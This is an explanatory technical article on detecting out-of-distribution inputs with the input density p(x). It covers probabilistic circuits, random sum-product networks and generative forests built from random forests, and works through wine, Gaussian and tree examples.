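# Detecting out-of-distribution inputs with the likelihoods of tractable generative models

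## Why a classifier needs the probability of its input

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising inputs that come from a different source than a model's training data. It is needed because a classifier returns a label for any input in the right format, however strange the content.

A program that grades wine might take laboratory measurements such as acidity, sugar and alcohol, and predict whether tasters would give the wine a score of 6 or higher. If its developers had data only on white wine and someone enters the measurements of a red, the program will still print a grade, because the columns and units match. It will perhaps attach a probability of 97%, but that figure is based entirely on patterns among white wines, which may not hold for reds.

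The user would benefit from a second number that drops when the measurements look unlike those of the training wines. *Joints in Random Forests* (Correia, Peharz and de Campos, 2020) reports this test on real wine data, using the input density p(x) as the second number. The density separated reds from whites almost perfectly, but only some classifiers can compute it.

### Where the input density comes from

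A classifier predicts a label y from measurements x. Most classifiers in everyday use, including ordinary random forests and neural networks, are discriminative, meaning they estimate only p(y|x), the probability of each label given the measurements. A generative classifier estimates the joint density p(x, y), which reflects how often the measurements and label occur together. It usually does this by taking p(y) from the share of each label in the training data, fitting a density p(x|y) to the measurements within each label, and multiplying the two.

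The product rule of probability connects the joint density to the conditional one: p(x, y) = p(y|x) p(x). Now add up both sides over all the labels. On the right, p(x) is the same for every label and the probabilities p(y|x) sum to one, so what remains is

p(x) = Σ p(x, y), with the sum running over every label y.

For the wine grader, the probability of an input x is p(x, good) + p(x, poor), which takes almost no computation once the joint density is available. *Likelihood Ratios and Generative Classifiers for Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection* (2019) gets this probability directly from a trained text classifier and uses it to detect requests outside the scope of a dialogue system.

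Dividing p(x, y) by p(x) gives p(y|x), which doesn't show how probable the input was. Suppose a white wine has joint densities of 0.06 for "good" and 0.02 for "poor", while a red has 0.00006 and 0.00002. Both wines have a 0.75 probability of being good, but their input densities are 0.08 and 0.00008. A discriminative classifier cannot measure this thousandfold difference because its training doesn't require an estimate of p(x).

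### Reading a density

For a continuous input x, the density p(x) gives the probability per unit of x near that value, and the probability of any exact value is zero. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) point out in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that a single density value cannot be interpreted as a probability, and that getting a probability requires integrating the density over a region.

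A density can exceed 1, and its value depends on the units. If the concentration of some compound in wine follows a normal curve with a standard deviation of 0.01 grams per litre, the density at the peak is about 40. In milligrams per litre, the peak is about 0.04. Switching from grams to milligrams subtracts 6.9 from the natural log-density of every wine. This doesn't change how the wines rank, but an alarm threshold chosen in grams would be useless in milligrams.

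Nonlinear rescaling does more damage. If a quantity u is spread evenly between 0 and 1, every value has density 1. If we record u² instead, the point u = 0.01 has density 50 and the point u = 1 has density 0.5, so two inputs that were equally ordinary now differ in density by a factor of 100. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, raise this as an objection to using p(x) as a detector at all. The ratio of two densities at the same point avoids the problem because it does not change with the coordinates.

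### A certain label on an absurd input

A classifier's p(y|x) can be close to 1 for an input whose density p(x) is close to 0, as an example with one measurement and two classes shows. Suppose class A produces values from a normal distribution with mean 0 and class B from one with mean 4, both with variance 1, and each class supplies half of the inputs. The input density is then half of A's density plus half of B's. The log odds in favour of B are 4x − 8, which is zero at x = 2 and grows without limit as x increases.

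The usual measure of doubt about the label is predictive entropy, −Σ p(y|x) log p(y|x). It is zero when one label has all the probability. With two labels, it peaks at log 2, about 0.69, when both are equally likely.

| x | Probability of class B | Predictive entropy | log p(x) | Share of genuine inputs with a lower density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.9997 | 0.003 | −1.6 | over 99% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.69 | −2.9 | about 5% |
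| 12 | 1, to 17 decimal places | practically 0 | −33.6 | under 1 in 10¹⁵ |

The point x = 12 lies 8 standard deviations from the centre of B, which contributes −8²/2 = −32 to its log-density under B. The constant in the normal curve and B's half share of the inputs subtract a further 0.92 and 0.69, for a total of −33.6. The point is 12 standard deviations from the centre of A, where the term corresponding to −32 is −72, so B is e⁴⁰ times more probable than A. The label is nearly certain because A fits the point far worse than B does, even though both fit it very badly.

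At x = 2 the two labels are equally likely, but the log-density of −2.9 is fairly ordinary, since about one genuine input in twenty has a lower one. An alarm based on the label's entropy would go off at x = 2 but not at x = 12.

The label probabilities here are correct. If x = 12 came from A or B, it almost certainly came from B. But p(y|x) is calculated on the assumption that x came from A or B, and only p(x) helps us judge whether that assumption is plausible.

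Trained neural networks behave in much the same way. Most end in a softmax, which turns raw scores into label probabilities. According to *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021), a softmax can learn intermediate probabilities where classes overlap, but its confidence does not drop on inputs far from the training data. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) shows this on a toy dataset of two interlocking crescents. The entropy of the predictions is high only along the boundary between the crescents, even when predictions from several networks are combined, whereas a density fitted to a network's internal features marks inputs as unfamiliar everywhere away from the data.

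Li and colleagues looked for both errors in image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Some ImageNet photographs show several objects and so have several correct labels. Although these photographs belong to the dataset, label uncertainty on them was well above average, and scores based on that uncertainty barely separated them from images of unseen classes. The opposite error occurred with pictures of striped textures from a different dataset. The classifiers were as confident on these as on normal photographs, and detection was no better than chance. Li and colleagues acknowledge that entropy does detect unfamiliar inputs on some benchmarks, but nothing guarantees that it will.

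### An idea from the 1990s

Checking inputs for novelty predates deep learning. Bishop (1994), in *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, identified inputs unlike the training data as an important source of error in neural networks once they enter routine industrial use. Bishop studied how an input's novelty relates to the output's reliability, and demonstrated a quantitative measure of novelty on the monitoring of oil flow in pipelines. Later researchers, including Nalisnick and colleagues and Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models*, credit Bishop with proposing to fit a density model to the training inputs and treat low-density inputs with suspicion. In the version Nalisnick and colleagues describe, the system makes no prediction for those inputs.

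Smyth and Mellstrom's *Detecting Novel Classes with Applications to Fault Diagnosis* had already described a classifier for a NASA task that could reject classes absent from its training. Smyth's *Probabilistic Anomaly Detection in Dynamic Systems* cites work from as early as 1977 that used thresholds on input densities. It also makes nearly the modern argument for generative models, which is that they are naturally suited to novelty detection, while discriminative models have no built-in mechanism for it.

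Smyth's own experiment monitored a 34-metre antenna in Goldstone, California, one of those NASA uses to track spacecraft. A neural network classified the antenna's sensor data as normal or as one of three known faults. Smyth added a density model, a mixture of ten normal distributions over two of the twelve input features, and a fifth state for "unknown". Between the eighth and tenth minutes of a test run, the combined system reported the unknown state, and a later check of the sensor record found real disturbances of unexplained origin. The network without the density model also detected something abnormal at that time, but classified it as one of the three known faults because it had no other label for abnormal data.

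Used alone, the density model detected unknown states about as well as the combination did, but it was significantly worse at telling the known states apart. Smyth also warned that generative models tend to scale poorly as the number of features grows, which is why the density model used only two of the twelve features.

To compute the probability of the unknown state by Bayes' rule, Smyth also needed a density for unknown inputs, and chose a flat one over a bounded range while conceding that the choice was "basically ill-posed". Flagging inputs whenever p(x) is low implicitly makes the same choice, because it ranks inputs as Bayes' rule would if unfamiliar inputs were spread evenly over the measurement scale. But unfamiliar inputs need not be spread evenly, and Nalisnick and colleagues found that some deep generative models trained on photographs of animals and vehicles gave higher densities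 to pictures of house numbers than to those photographs.

### Kinds of unfamiliar input

An input can be unfamiliar in several ways, and a sensible response to one may be a poor response to another.

An outlier is a rare member of the familiar distribution, such as a white wine with a very unusual sugar content. Its low density is correct, but the source of the data has not changed. *Novelty and Outlier Detection*, in the manual for the scikit-learn software library, makes a related distinction based on the training data. It uses "outlier detection" when the training data already contain outliers, and "novelty detection", which is the wine grader's task, when the training data are clean and the goal is to examine new observations.

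If an input belongs to a class the classifier wasn't trained on, every label the classifier can choose is wrong, so the only good outcome is to flag the input. Li and colleagues give the example of an airplane shown to a classifier of cats and dogs.

A new domain keeps the labels but changes how the inputs look, as when typed characters replace handwritten ones or scans come from another hospital's machine. The classifier may still be right on these inputs, and Li and colleagues argue that in many such cases developers should want it to cope with the change instead of flagging it. Yet in one of their own tests, they counted it as a failure when a language model that classifies whether one sentence follows from another stayed confident on sentence pairs from a different dataset. One of the two datasets they used, SNLI, has the same task and the same three labels, so confidence there is not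 obviously a fault.

Red wine is a different subpopulation, meaning a part of a larger dataset defined by a known attribute. The quality label still applies to red wine, though the relationship between the measurements and quality may differ. Subpopulations are convenient for experiments because the attribute shows whether each input is out of distribution. They also resemble a common mistake in practice, where a dataset leaves out a group that the finished system later encounters.

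The input density reduces all of these to one number, so a low value does not distinguish a strange white wine from an ordinary red.

### Scoring a detector

Since densities have no fixed scale, researchers mostly judge a detector by how well it ranks out-of-distribution inputs below in-distribution ones. For example, under a model trained on white wine, five white wines from the test set might have log-densities of −1.5, −2, −3, −4 and −9, and four reds might have −3.5, −8, −10 and −14. The detector's score is the fraction of red-white pairs in which the red has the lower log-density. The red at −3.5 is lower than three of the whites, the red at −8 is lower than four, and the other two are lower than all five. The score is therefore 17 out of 20, or 0.85.

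This fraction is the ROC AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of reds caught against the share of whites flagged by mistake as the alarm threshold varies. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. A value well below 0.5 means the ranking is reversed, with unfamiliar inputs looking more normal than familiar ones.

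A detector with a respectable ROC AUC can still raise too many false alarms to be usable. The false-alarm rate at 95% detection is the share of in-distribution inputs flagged when the threshold is set to catch at least 95% of the OOD inputs. With only four reds, that means catching all of them, so the threshold has to rise to −3.5. Two of the five whites lie below that, so the false-alarm rate is 40%. Catching only three of the four reds would halve it to 20%.

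Papers differ on whether the 95% refers to in-distribution or OOD inputs. Li and colleagues use the name FPR@95 for the share of OOD inputs that pass as normal when the threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution inputs. In the wine example, this means accepting all five whites, the lowest of which scores −9. Two of the four reds also pass, so the figure is 50% instead of 40%. By this measure, scores based on label uncertainty missed more than 60% of OOD images on average across 14 image classifiers.

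## How a probabilistic circuit computes the density of an input

Adding up p(x, y) over the labels is easy, but modelling p(x, y) becomes harder with every extra feature. Smyth's antenna monitor modelled only two of its twelve features for this reason. A probabilistic circuit builds a joint density over hundreds of features from simple densities over single features, using only multiplication and weighted averages. Much of the literature uses an older name, sum-product network, for the main type of circuit.

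### Leaves, products and sums

A probabilistic circuit is a graph of small calculations that leads from the input to a single output without looping back. *Probabilistic Circuits as Reasoning Machines in Artificial Intelligence (Part I)* (Peharz, 2026) describes circuits built from three types of node. A leaf node holds a simple distribution, such as a normal curve for a wine's alcohol content, and outputs the density of the observed value. A product node multiplies its inputs. A sum node takes a weighted average of its inputs, using nonnegative weights that add up to 1.

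Multiplying densities treats the features as independent. If one leaf covers acidity and another covers sugar, their product describes a single style of wine in which acidity doesn't help predict sugar. A sum node averages several such products, so it can describe wines of several styles. Acidity and sugar can be closely related across these styles, because a bottle's acidity helps predict its style, and its style helps predict its sugar. By averaging enough products, a sum node can approximate any density.

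The scope of a node is the set of features that its output depends on. A circuit needs to meet two conditions on scopes:

- Decomposability: the inputs of a product node have no features in common.
- Smoothness: the inputs of a sum node all have the same scope.

Without decomposability, a product node could multiply two standard normal densities over the same feature. The area under their product is only about 0.28 instead of 1, so the product is not a density. Smoothness fails if a sum node averages a density for acidity alone with a density for acidity and sugar together. The acidity term stays the same however large the sugar value gets, so the total over all possible wines is infinite. Making a circuit smooth usually takes little computation, and *Smoothing Structured Decomposable Circuits* (2019) gives an almost linear-time algorithm for a common class of circuits. Decomposability, however,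 restricts what a circuit of a given size can represent.

When both conditions hold, every node outputs a proper density over its own scope. The leaves are chosen to be densities. A product of densities over separate features integrates to 1 × 1 = 1, and a weighted average of densities integrates to the sum of the weights, which is also 1. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bhumika K, Vidhya S and Krishnan, 2026) uses the densities at intermediate nodes to trace a change in the data to particular features.

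### A circuit worked by hand

Suppose there are two features, x1 and x2, and every leaf is a normal distribution with variance 1. Class 1 is a mixture of two components, one centred at (0, 0) with weight 0.6 and one centred at (3, 3) with weight 0.4. Class 2 has a single component centred at (0, 3). Half of the inputs come from each class.

This circuit needs four leaves, two for each feature, centred at 0 and 3. Three product nodes combine them into the three components. One sum node forms class 1. The root is also a sum node, and it averages the two classes. The circuit has ten connections.

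To find the density at (0, 0), the circuit first evaluates its leaves. A leaf centred at 0 outputs 0.3989, the peak of its curve, and a leaf centred at 3 outputs 0.0044.

| Component | x1 leaf | x2 leaf | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1, centred at (0, 0) | 0.3989 | 0.3989 | 0.1592 |
| Class 1, centred at (3, 3) | 0.0044 | 0.0044 | 0.00002 |
| Class 2, centred at (0, 3) | 0.3989 | 0.0044 | 0.0018 |

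The class 1 sum node outputs 0.6 × 0.1592 + 0.4 × 0.00002 = 0.0955, and the class 2 sum node outputs 0.0018. The root averages these to get p(x) = 0.0486, so the log-density is about −3.0. The same two outputs also classify the input as class 1, since class 1 accounts for 98% of their sum.

Now suppose the laboratory lost x2, so we know only that x1 = 0. We set both x2 leaves to 1 and repeat the calculation. The three products become 0.3989, 0.0044 and 0.3989. Class 1 then outputs 0.241, class 2 outputs 0.399, and the root outputs p(x1 = 0) = 0.32. The more probable label changes to class 2, at 62%, because all of class 2 lies around x1 = 0, while 40% of class 1 lies around x1 = 3.

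The incomplete input's density of 0.32 has a log of −1.1. This is higher than the complete input's log density, but it doesn't show that the incomplete input is more ordinary, because a density over one feature and a density over two have different units. A detector that accepts incomplete inputs needs a separate threshold for each pattern of missing features, or some other way to put the scores on a common scale.

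The point (3, 0) is a good test for a detector because both of its values are common on their own. The circuit gives p(x1 = 3) = 0.083 and p(x2 = 0) = 0.12. If the features were independent, the density would be the product of these, about 0.01. The circuit computes a joint density of 0.0009 (log density −7.0), 54 times lower than at (0, 0). The classifier would still assign class 1 a probability of 99%.

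### Why one pass is enough

Removing x2 from a density means integrating over every value that x2 could take. For a general model, this quickly becomes infeasible as the number of removed features grows. With 20 missing features and a grid of only 10 values for each, the model must be evaluated at 10²⁰ combinations. Leland (2025) notes in *On the Hardness of Approximating Distributions with Tractable Probabilistic Models* that the general problem is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting problems that computer scientists believe have no efficient solution.

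A smooth and decomposable circuit avoids the search because the integral over x2 can move down through the graph, as Peharz shows. At a sum node, the integral of a weighted average equals the weighted average of the integrals, so the integral moves to each input. At a product node, decomposability guarantees that x2 appears in only one input. The other inputs are constant with respect to x2, so the integral moves to the input that contains it. This continues down to the leaves for x2, each of which is a density over x2 alone and integrates to 1.

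The calculation therefore consists of setting some leaves to 1 and evaluating the circuit once from the bottom up. Each connection involves one multiplication or addition, so the number of operations is proportional to the number of connections. *Fast and Expressive Multi-Byte Prediction with Probabilistic Circuits* (2025) states this result for any subset of features, provided that the leaves are easy to integrate. Summing over the labels to get p(x) works the same way, with the label as the missing variable.

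Computing a conditional density takes two passes, one for the numerator and one for the denominator. In the example, the density of x2 = 0 given x1 = 0 is 0.0486 / 0.32, or about 0.15. A wine grader could use a conditional density to check whether the alcohol reading is unusual given the other measurements.

Reusing nodes keeps the circuit small. For example, a circuit over 20 features might use a sum node for each feature to average two leaves, then multiply the 20 results. This circuit has only 60 connections, but the equivalent ordinary mixture has 2²⁰ components, over a million. The features in this example are all independent. Practical circuits alternate sums and products over many levels, so they can represent dependence between features while still reusing nodes.

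Evaluating a circuit in time linear in its size is only useful if that size is manageable. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) points out that size can become the bottleneck, and that circuits compiled from logical formulas grow exponentially with the size of the formula in the worst case.

### Random sum-product networks

The two conditions make circuits awkward to design. Earlier researchers built the structure by hand or learned it from data, for example by clustering the training examples and testing which features were independent. In *Probabilistic Deep Learning using Random Sum-Product Networks*, Peharz, Trapp and colleagues (2018) chose the structure at random and trained the parameters with ordinary neural network methods. They called the result a random tensorised sum-product network, or RAT-SPN.

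The construction starts from a region graph, which is a plan of how to divide up the features:

1. Split the full set of features at random into two equal halves, then split each half again, down to a chosen depth. For a 28 × 28 image, two rounds turn 784 pixels into four groups of 196.
2. Return to the full set and repeat with new random splits, perhaps 20 times.
3. Place several leaf distributions on each of the smallest groups, several sum nodes on each intermediate group, and one sum node per class on the full set.
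4. For each split, multiply every node on one half by every node on the other, and connect all of these products to every sum node of the group they came from.

With 10 sum nodes on each half and 20 repetitions, each class root averages 20 × 10 × 10 = 2,000 products. The circuit is decomposable because the two halves never overlap, and smooth because all the products for a group cover the same features. The random splits ignore the layout of the image, so the method would work equally well if someone scrambled the pixels of every image in the same way.

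Each root outputs p(x | class) for one class, so p(x) is the sum of the root outputs weighted by the class priors. With ten equally common digits, p(x) is the average of the ten outputs.

Peharz and colleagues used normal leaves and fixed every variance at 1, because learning the variances made results worse. With the variances fixed, the log-density of a 784-pixel image cannot exceed 784 × (−0.919), or about −720. A component reaches this maximum when every pixel equals the mean of its leaf, and averaging components cannot raise it. The corresponding density is about 10⁻³¹³, which is too small for standard computer arithmetic to represent accurately. Programs therefore work with logarithms, which turn products into sums.

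### Training for the label and for the input

A circuit can learn to classify without learning where inputs usually lie. Peharz and colleagues controlled this with a weight λ between 0 and 1 and minimised

λ × CE + (1 − λ) × nLL.

CE is the cross-entropy, the average of −log p(y|x) for the correct label. The term nLL is the normalised negative log-likelihood, the average of −log p(x|y) for the correct class, divided by the number of features. Writing S_c(x) for the output of the root for class c, N for the number of training examples and d for the number of features, the two terms are

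CE = −(1/N) Σ log [S_y(x) / Σ_c S_c(x)]

nLL = −(1/(N d)) Σ log S_y(x),

where the outer sums run over the training examples.

At λ = 1 only the cross-entropy remains. It depends only on the ratios between the roots, so the circuit learns no more about p(x) than a discriminative classifier does. The circuit's density must still integrate to 1, but the loss does not depend on whether that density lies near the data. The value the circuit returns for p(x) is therefore a by-product of learning to separate the classes. A circuit trained this way can be useless for detecting unfamiliar inputs even though its architecture is suited to the task.

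When λ is below 1, training also favors a high density for the training inputs, because with equal class priors the likelihood term log p(x|y) equals log p(y|x) + log p(x) plus a constant. For 784 pixels and λ = 0.2, the weight on log p(x) is 0.8/784, or about 0.001. This small weight still matters because the log-densities of images can differ by hundreds, while the cross-entropy of a good digit classifier is below 0.1.

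Peharz and colleagues tested the trade-off on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They trained their most accurate classifier for another 20 passes through the data at various values of λ and measured both accuracy and log-likelihood. At λ = 0.2, the circuit classified 97.58% of test digits correctly, compared with 98.19% for the best RAT-SPN in their main comparison and 98.32% for the best conventional neural network. Gaining a usable input density therefore lowered accuracy by roughly 0.6 percentage points relative to the best RAT-SPN. Peharz and colleagues then tested the λ = 0.2 model with digits from other datasets.

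They also deleted pixels at random and set the corresponding leaves to 1. With more than 60% of the pixels missing, the λ = 0.2 circuit was far more accurate than the neural network. The λ = 1 circuit was only about as robust as the network, even though it could also compute marginals exactly. The λ = 0.2 circuit's advantage came from having learned a realistic distribution of the pixels.

During the original training, Peharz and colleagues used a version of dropout, a technique from neural networks, to randomly remove inputs and parts of sum nodes. Without it, accuracy stayed below 97%. Ventola, Braun and colleagues later used dropout at prediction time to estimate how uncertain a circuit's output is, in *Probabilistic Circuits That Know What They Don't Know* (2023).

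### What other density models can compute

Circuits are one of several model families that researchers use to score inputs. The families differ in which densities they can compute exactly.

| Model | Density of a complete input | Density with features missing |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic circuit | Exact | Exact for any subset |
| Gaussian mixture | Exact | Exact for any subset |
| Normalising flow | Exact | Generally needs approximation |
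| Autoregressive model | Exact | Exact if the missing features come last in the model's order |
| Variational autoencoder | Lower bound on the log-density | Generally needs approximation |

A Gaussian mixture is a circuit with one sum node whose leaves are normal distributions over all the features. To remove a missing feature, we delete its entries from each leaf's mean vector and covariance matrix.

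A normalising flow passes samples from a simple distribution through a series of reversible functions. To score an input, it runs the functions backwards to find the starting point, then multiplies the density there by a factor that accounts for how much the functions stretch or squeeze the space. Running the functions backwards requires every feature, so if even one value is missing, computing the density of the remaining features requires integrating a function defined by a neural network.

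An autoregressive model predicts the features in a fixed order, each from the ones before it, and multiplies the resulting probabilities. If the last ten pixels of an image are missing, it can stop before them. If the first ten are missing and each can take 256 values, computing the exact probability of the remaining pixels requires a sum over 256¹⁰ combinations, about 10²⁴.

A variational autoencoder generates an input from a hidden code, so the density of an input is an average over infinitely many codes. In practice, researchers estimate a lower bound on the logarithm of the density. A low bound may mean that the input is improbable or that the bound is loose for that input.

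If every input is complete, a flow or an autoregressive model is enough for a simple likelihood detector. A circuit is more useful when a laboratory result is missing or when we want to know which measurement is unusual. For all of these models, the density is exact only under the model's own distribution, which will differ from the true distribution of the data if the model is badly fitted.

### How far circuits have scaled

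Peharz estimates that RAT-SPNs ran about 50 times slower than comparable neural networks, because their many small, scattered operations run inefficiently on graphics processors. A 2020 successor, einsum networks, grouped these operations into larger ones and reduced the slowdown to about a factor of five.

Large sum layers were the next obstacle, because a layer that connects h nodes to another h nodes needs h² weights. In *Scaling Probabilistic Circuits via Monarch Matrices*, Zhang, Dang and colleagues (2025) replaced each full table of weights with two sparse ones, which together need only about 2h^1.5 weights. For h = 2¹⁸ (about 262,000), this reduces the computation by a factor of 256. It let them raise h from 2¹⁵ to 2¹⁹ in their text models.

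The table compares the new circuits with the best earlier circuit that Zhang and colleagues tested under the same conditions, and with the strongest neural model they listed. Bits per character and bits per value are average negative log-likelihoods in base 2. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options the model chooses between at each step. Lower values are better for all three metrics.

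| Benchmark | Earlier circuit | Zhang and colleagues | Best neural model listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text8, bits per character | 1.69 | 1.57 | 1.47 or less |
| One Billion Word, perplexity | 321 | 190 | 40 or less |
| ImageNet at 32 × 32, bits per value | 5.08 | 4.62 | 3.72 |
| ImageNet at 64 × 64, bits per value | 5.05 | 4.33 | 3.40 |

On Text8, a set of passages in lowercase letters, the circuit scored better than the normalising flows in the comparison and came close to the best diffusion model. On images it scored worse than even RealNVP, a flow from 2017, which reached 4.28 bits per value at the smaller size. A gap of 0.9 bits per value from the best model adds up to almost 2,800 bits over a 32 × 32 colour image.

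The image circuits also modelled only individual 8 × 8 patches. A detector that added up the patch scores would give a photograph the same score as a copy with its patches shuffled, so it would miss any anomaly in how the patches are arranged.

Further growth has brought smaller gains. Shao and Liu (2026), in *Latent State Utilization in Probabilistic Circuits*, trained circuits on 16 × 16 crops of ImageNet photographs. These circuits attach a hidden variable to each observed value, and giving the hidden variables more states allows a more detailed model. Going from 16 states to 32 improved the average log-likelihood by 97, but going from 512 to 1,024 improved it by only 13. An outdated optimiser is unlikely to explain the smaller gains, because Shao and Liu used a recent training method that updates the weights after each small batch of data. Liu and Van den Broeck (2025), in *Rethinking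 Probabilistic Circuit Parameter Learning*, had found that this method converged faster and reached higher likelihoods than existing methods.

Shao and Liu also measured how much information the circuits captured about the relationship between one part of an image and the rest. A hidden variable with 2,048 states can carry at most 11 bits between the two parts. The trained circuits carried 3.6 bits on average, while the photographs contained at least 8.4 bits by a neural estimate. Training therefore left some of the circuits' capacity unused. Choosing better starting weights and a better arrangement of the hidden variables improved the log-likelihood by only about 9 to 12 units.

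*The Expressivity Boundary of Probabilistic Circuits* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares circuits with Transformers, the networks behind large language models, to find structural causes of the circuits' weaker performance. One cause is that a circuit predicts the next word by averaging a limited set of distributions, and an average of broad distributions cannot be sharply peaked. When a softmax replaced this average, the model performed about as well as a small Transformer on the Penn Treebank, a standard text benchmark. But a softmax is not a weighted average of densities, so the modified model loses the property that lets a circuit compute exact marginals efficiently.

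The other cause is that these circuits fix in advance which groups of features they combine, whereas a Transformer can combine different words for each input. On a larger set of Wikipedia text, the modified model still performed worse than the Transformer. Circuits that split the same features in several ways, as RAT-SPNs do, are strictly more expressive than those with one fixed scheme, but according to Zhao and colleagues, how to train them effectively is an open problem.

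Some researchers now place circuits inside larger neural networks. *Breaking the Factorization Barrier in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) does this in a language model, where the circuit keeps the sums over possible words tractable.

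## How a random forest becomes a density model

Correia and colleagues take the structure of a probabilistic circuit from a random forest, rather than choosing it at random as in a random sum-product network. People who work with tabular data have often already trained a random forest as a classifier. The splits it uses to predict labels become the circuit's sum nodes, so the same trees can also compute p(x).

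### Trees and forests

A decision tree classifies an input through a series of tests on single features, such as whether a wine's alcohol content is above 11%. Each test sends the input down one branch, and the last branch ends in a leaf. The possible inputs that reach a given leaf form a box-shaped region called its cell, and the cells cover the whole input space without overlapping. The tree's prediction is the share of each label among the training examples in the input's cell.

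The learning algorithm chooses each split to separate the labels as well as possible. If it continues until every leaf contains only one label, a single tree fits the training data too closely. A random forest reduces this problem by growing many trees and averaging their predictions. Each tree learns from a random resample of the data, and each split can use only a random subset of the features. Correia and colleagues used 100 trees for their tests with missing data.

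### From splits to sum nodes

The conversion keeps the shape of the tree. Every split becomes a sum node that weights each branch by the fraction of the split's training examples that go down it. Every leaf becomes a density over the features and the label, fitted to the training examples in that leaf and set to zero outside the leaf's cell.

Correia and colleagues illustrate this with a tree trained on 100 examples. The feature X1 is 0 or 1, and X2 is continuous. The first split sends the 20 examples with X2 above 0.5 to one leaf and the other 80 to a second split, which divides them equally by X1. The first sum node therefore has weights 0.2 and 0.8, and the second has weights 0.5 and 0.5.

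As a numerical example, suppose X2 ranges from 0 to 1 and is uniform within each cell. Each cell covers half of that range, so the density of X2 inside it is 2. Suppose also that X1 is equally likely to be 0 or 1 in the leaf with X2 above 0.5. In the other two leaves, the split on X1 has fixed its value, so that value has probability 1.

| Leaf | Examples of class 0 and class 1 | Product of weights | Density within the leaf | p(x) | Probability of class 1 |
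|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X2 > 0.5 | 20 and 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 × 2 = 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| X2 ≤ 0.5, X1 = 0 | 0 and 40 | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 | 1 × 2 = 2 | 0.8 | 1 |
| X2 ≤ 0.5, X1 = 1 | 10 and 30 | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 | 1 × 2 = 2 | 0.8 | 0.75 |

The input with X1 = 1 and X2 = 0.3 has a density of 0.8 and an uncertain label. The input with X1 = 0 and X2 = 0.9 has a density of only 0.2, but its label is certain.

An input with X2 = 1.3 lies outside the range. The original tree would still assign it to class 0 with certainty, because 1.3 is greater than 0.5, but the converted tree gives it a density of zero. That is a clear warning, but it doesn't show how far outside the range the input is, since X2 = 1.01 and X2 = 1,000 both get zero. Normal distributions in the leaves give a graded score instead, as long as the outermost cells have no outer boundary.

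The converted tree can also handle a missing X1. For X2 = 0.3, both lower leaves contribute, so p(X2 = 0.3) is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. Class 1 accounts for 70 of the 80 examples in those leaves, so its probability is 87.5%. The original tree cannot continue past its second split without a value for X1.

A complete input reaches only one leaf, so at most one branch of each sum node has a nonzero value. Circuits with this property are called deterministic, and their maximum-likelihood weights are the fractions of each node's training examples that go down each branch. The conversion therefore needs no further weight training, only a density for each leaf.

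### Densities for the leaves

The simplest choice is a fully factorised leaf, which multiplies a separate density for each feature. *Towards Robust Classification with Deep Generative Forests* (Correia, Peharz and de Campos, 2020) uses a normal distribution for each continuous feature and a table of probabilities for each categorical one. The other choice is to run LearnSPN, an algorithm that uses the examples in the leaf to learn a small circuit that can represent dependence between features. *Joints in Random Forests* uses LearnSPN only in leaves with more than 30 examples and keeps smaller leaves factorised.

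With 30% of the feature values missing, LearnSPN leaves gave higher accuracy than factorised leaves on only about half of 21 datasets. They raised accuracy from 93.0% to 94.7% on the robot dataset but lowered it from 91.1% to 85.7% on the splice dataset.

Small leaves are common because the trees keep splitting until each leaf holds a single class or a single example. A normal curve's variance can't be estimated from one example, so a preset rule determines the curve's width. A tree made entirely of single-example leaves would resemble a kernel density estimator, which averages small bumps centred on the training points, except that the tree cuts each bump off at the boundary of its leaf. At the other extreme, a tree with no splits is the leaf model fitted to the whole dataset.

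### What the theorems guarantee

Under Theorem 1, the converted tree makes exactly the same predictions as the original for every complete input with p(x) above zero. The theorem assumes that the leaves are class-factorised (the label is independent of the features within a leaf) and that each leaf's label probabilities are the observed shares of the labels in that leaf.

A converted tree keeps its original predictions because only one leaf contributes to a complete input. If w is the product of the weights on the path to that leaf, then p(x, y) = w × p(x | leaf) × p(y | leaf). Summing over the labels gives p(x) = w × p(x | leaf), and dividing p(x, y) by p(x) leaves p(y | leaf), the tree's original prediction. The result extends to forests that average the predictions of their trees. A user can therefore convert an existing forest without changing the labels it predicts, except for inputs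 where p(x) is zero and the division is undefined.

But the density of the features cancels in this argument, so the predictions would be the same if that density were badly wrong. Theorem 2 deals with its accuracy. It assumes independent training examples from one distribution, splits along single features, and class-factorised leaves with a uniform density over each cell. It also needs two conditions to hold as the number of examples n grows:

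- The number of cells, multiplied by log(n)/n, goes to zero.
- The probability that a random input falls in a cell wider than any fixed size goes to zero.

Under these assumptions the model converges to the true distribution p*, meaning that Σ ∫ |p(x, y) − p*(x, y)| dx goes to zero, where the sum is over the labels y. If features are missing at random, the classifier therefore approaches the best possible one for every pattern of missing features.

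The forests in the experiments may not satisfy these conditions. When labels are noisy, splitting until the leaves are pure makes the number of leaves grow roughly in proportion to n, so the first condition fails. When one feature determines the label, the tree can stop after a few splits and leave its cells wide in every other direction, which violates the second. The experiments also used normal densities or LearnSPN models in the leaves instead of uniform densities.

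Even where Theorem 2 applies, it limits only the total error, while out-of-distribution detection depends on the model's density in regions where the true density is close to zero. If the true density in some region is 10⁻¹² and the model's is 10⁻⁶, the model's density is a million times too high for inputs there, but the difference adds almost nothing to the total error unless the region is enormous.

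### One density from many trees

A generative forest (GeF) is a forest of converted trees. Like a random forest, it averages the label probabilities p(y|x) of its trees. Each tree has its own joint density, but averaging the conditional probabilities doesn't define one for the whole forest, so there is no single p(x) to monitor.

GeF+ solves this by adding one more sum node that joins all T trees with equal weights:

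p(x, y) = (1/T) Σ pⱼ(x, y), with the sum running over the trees j.

Summing over the labels shows that p(x) is the average of the densities from the individual trees.

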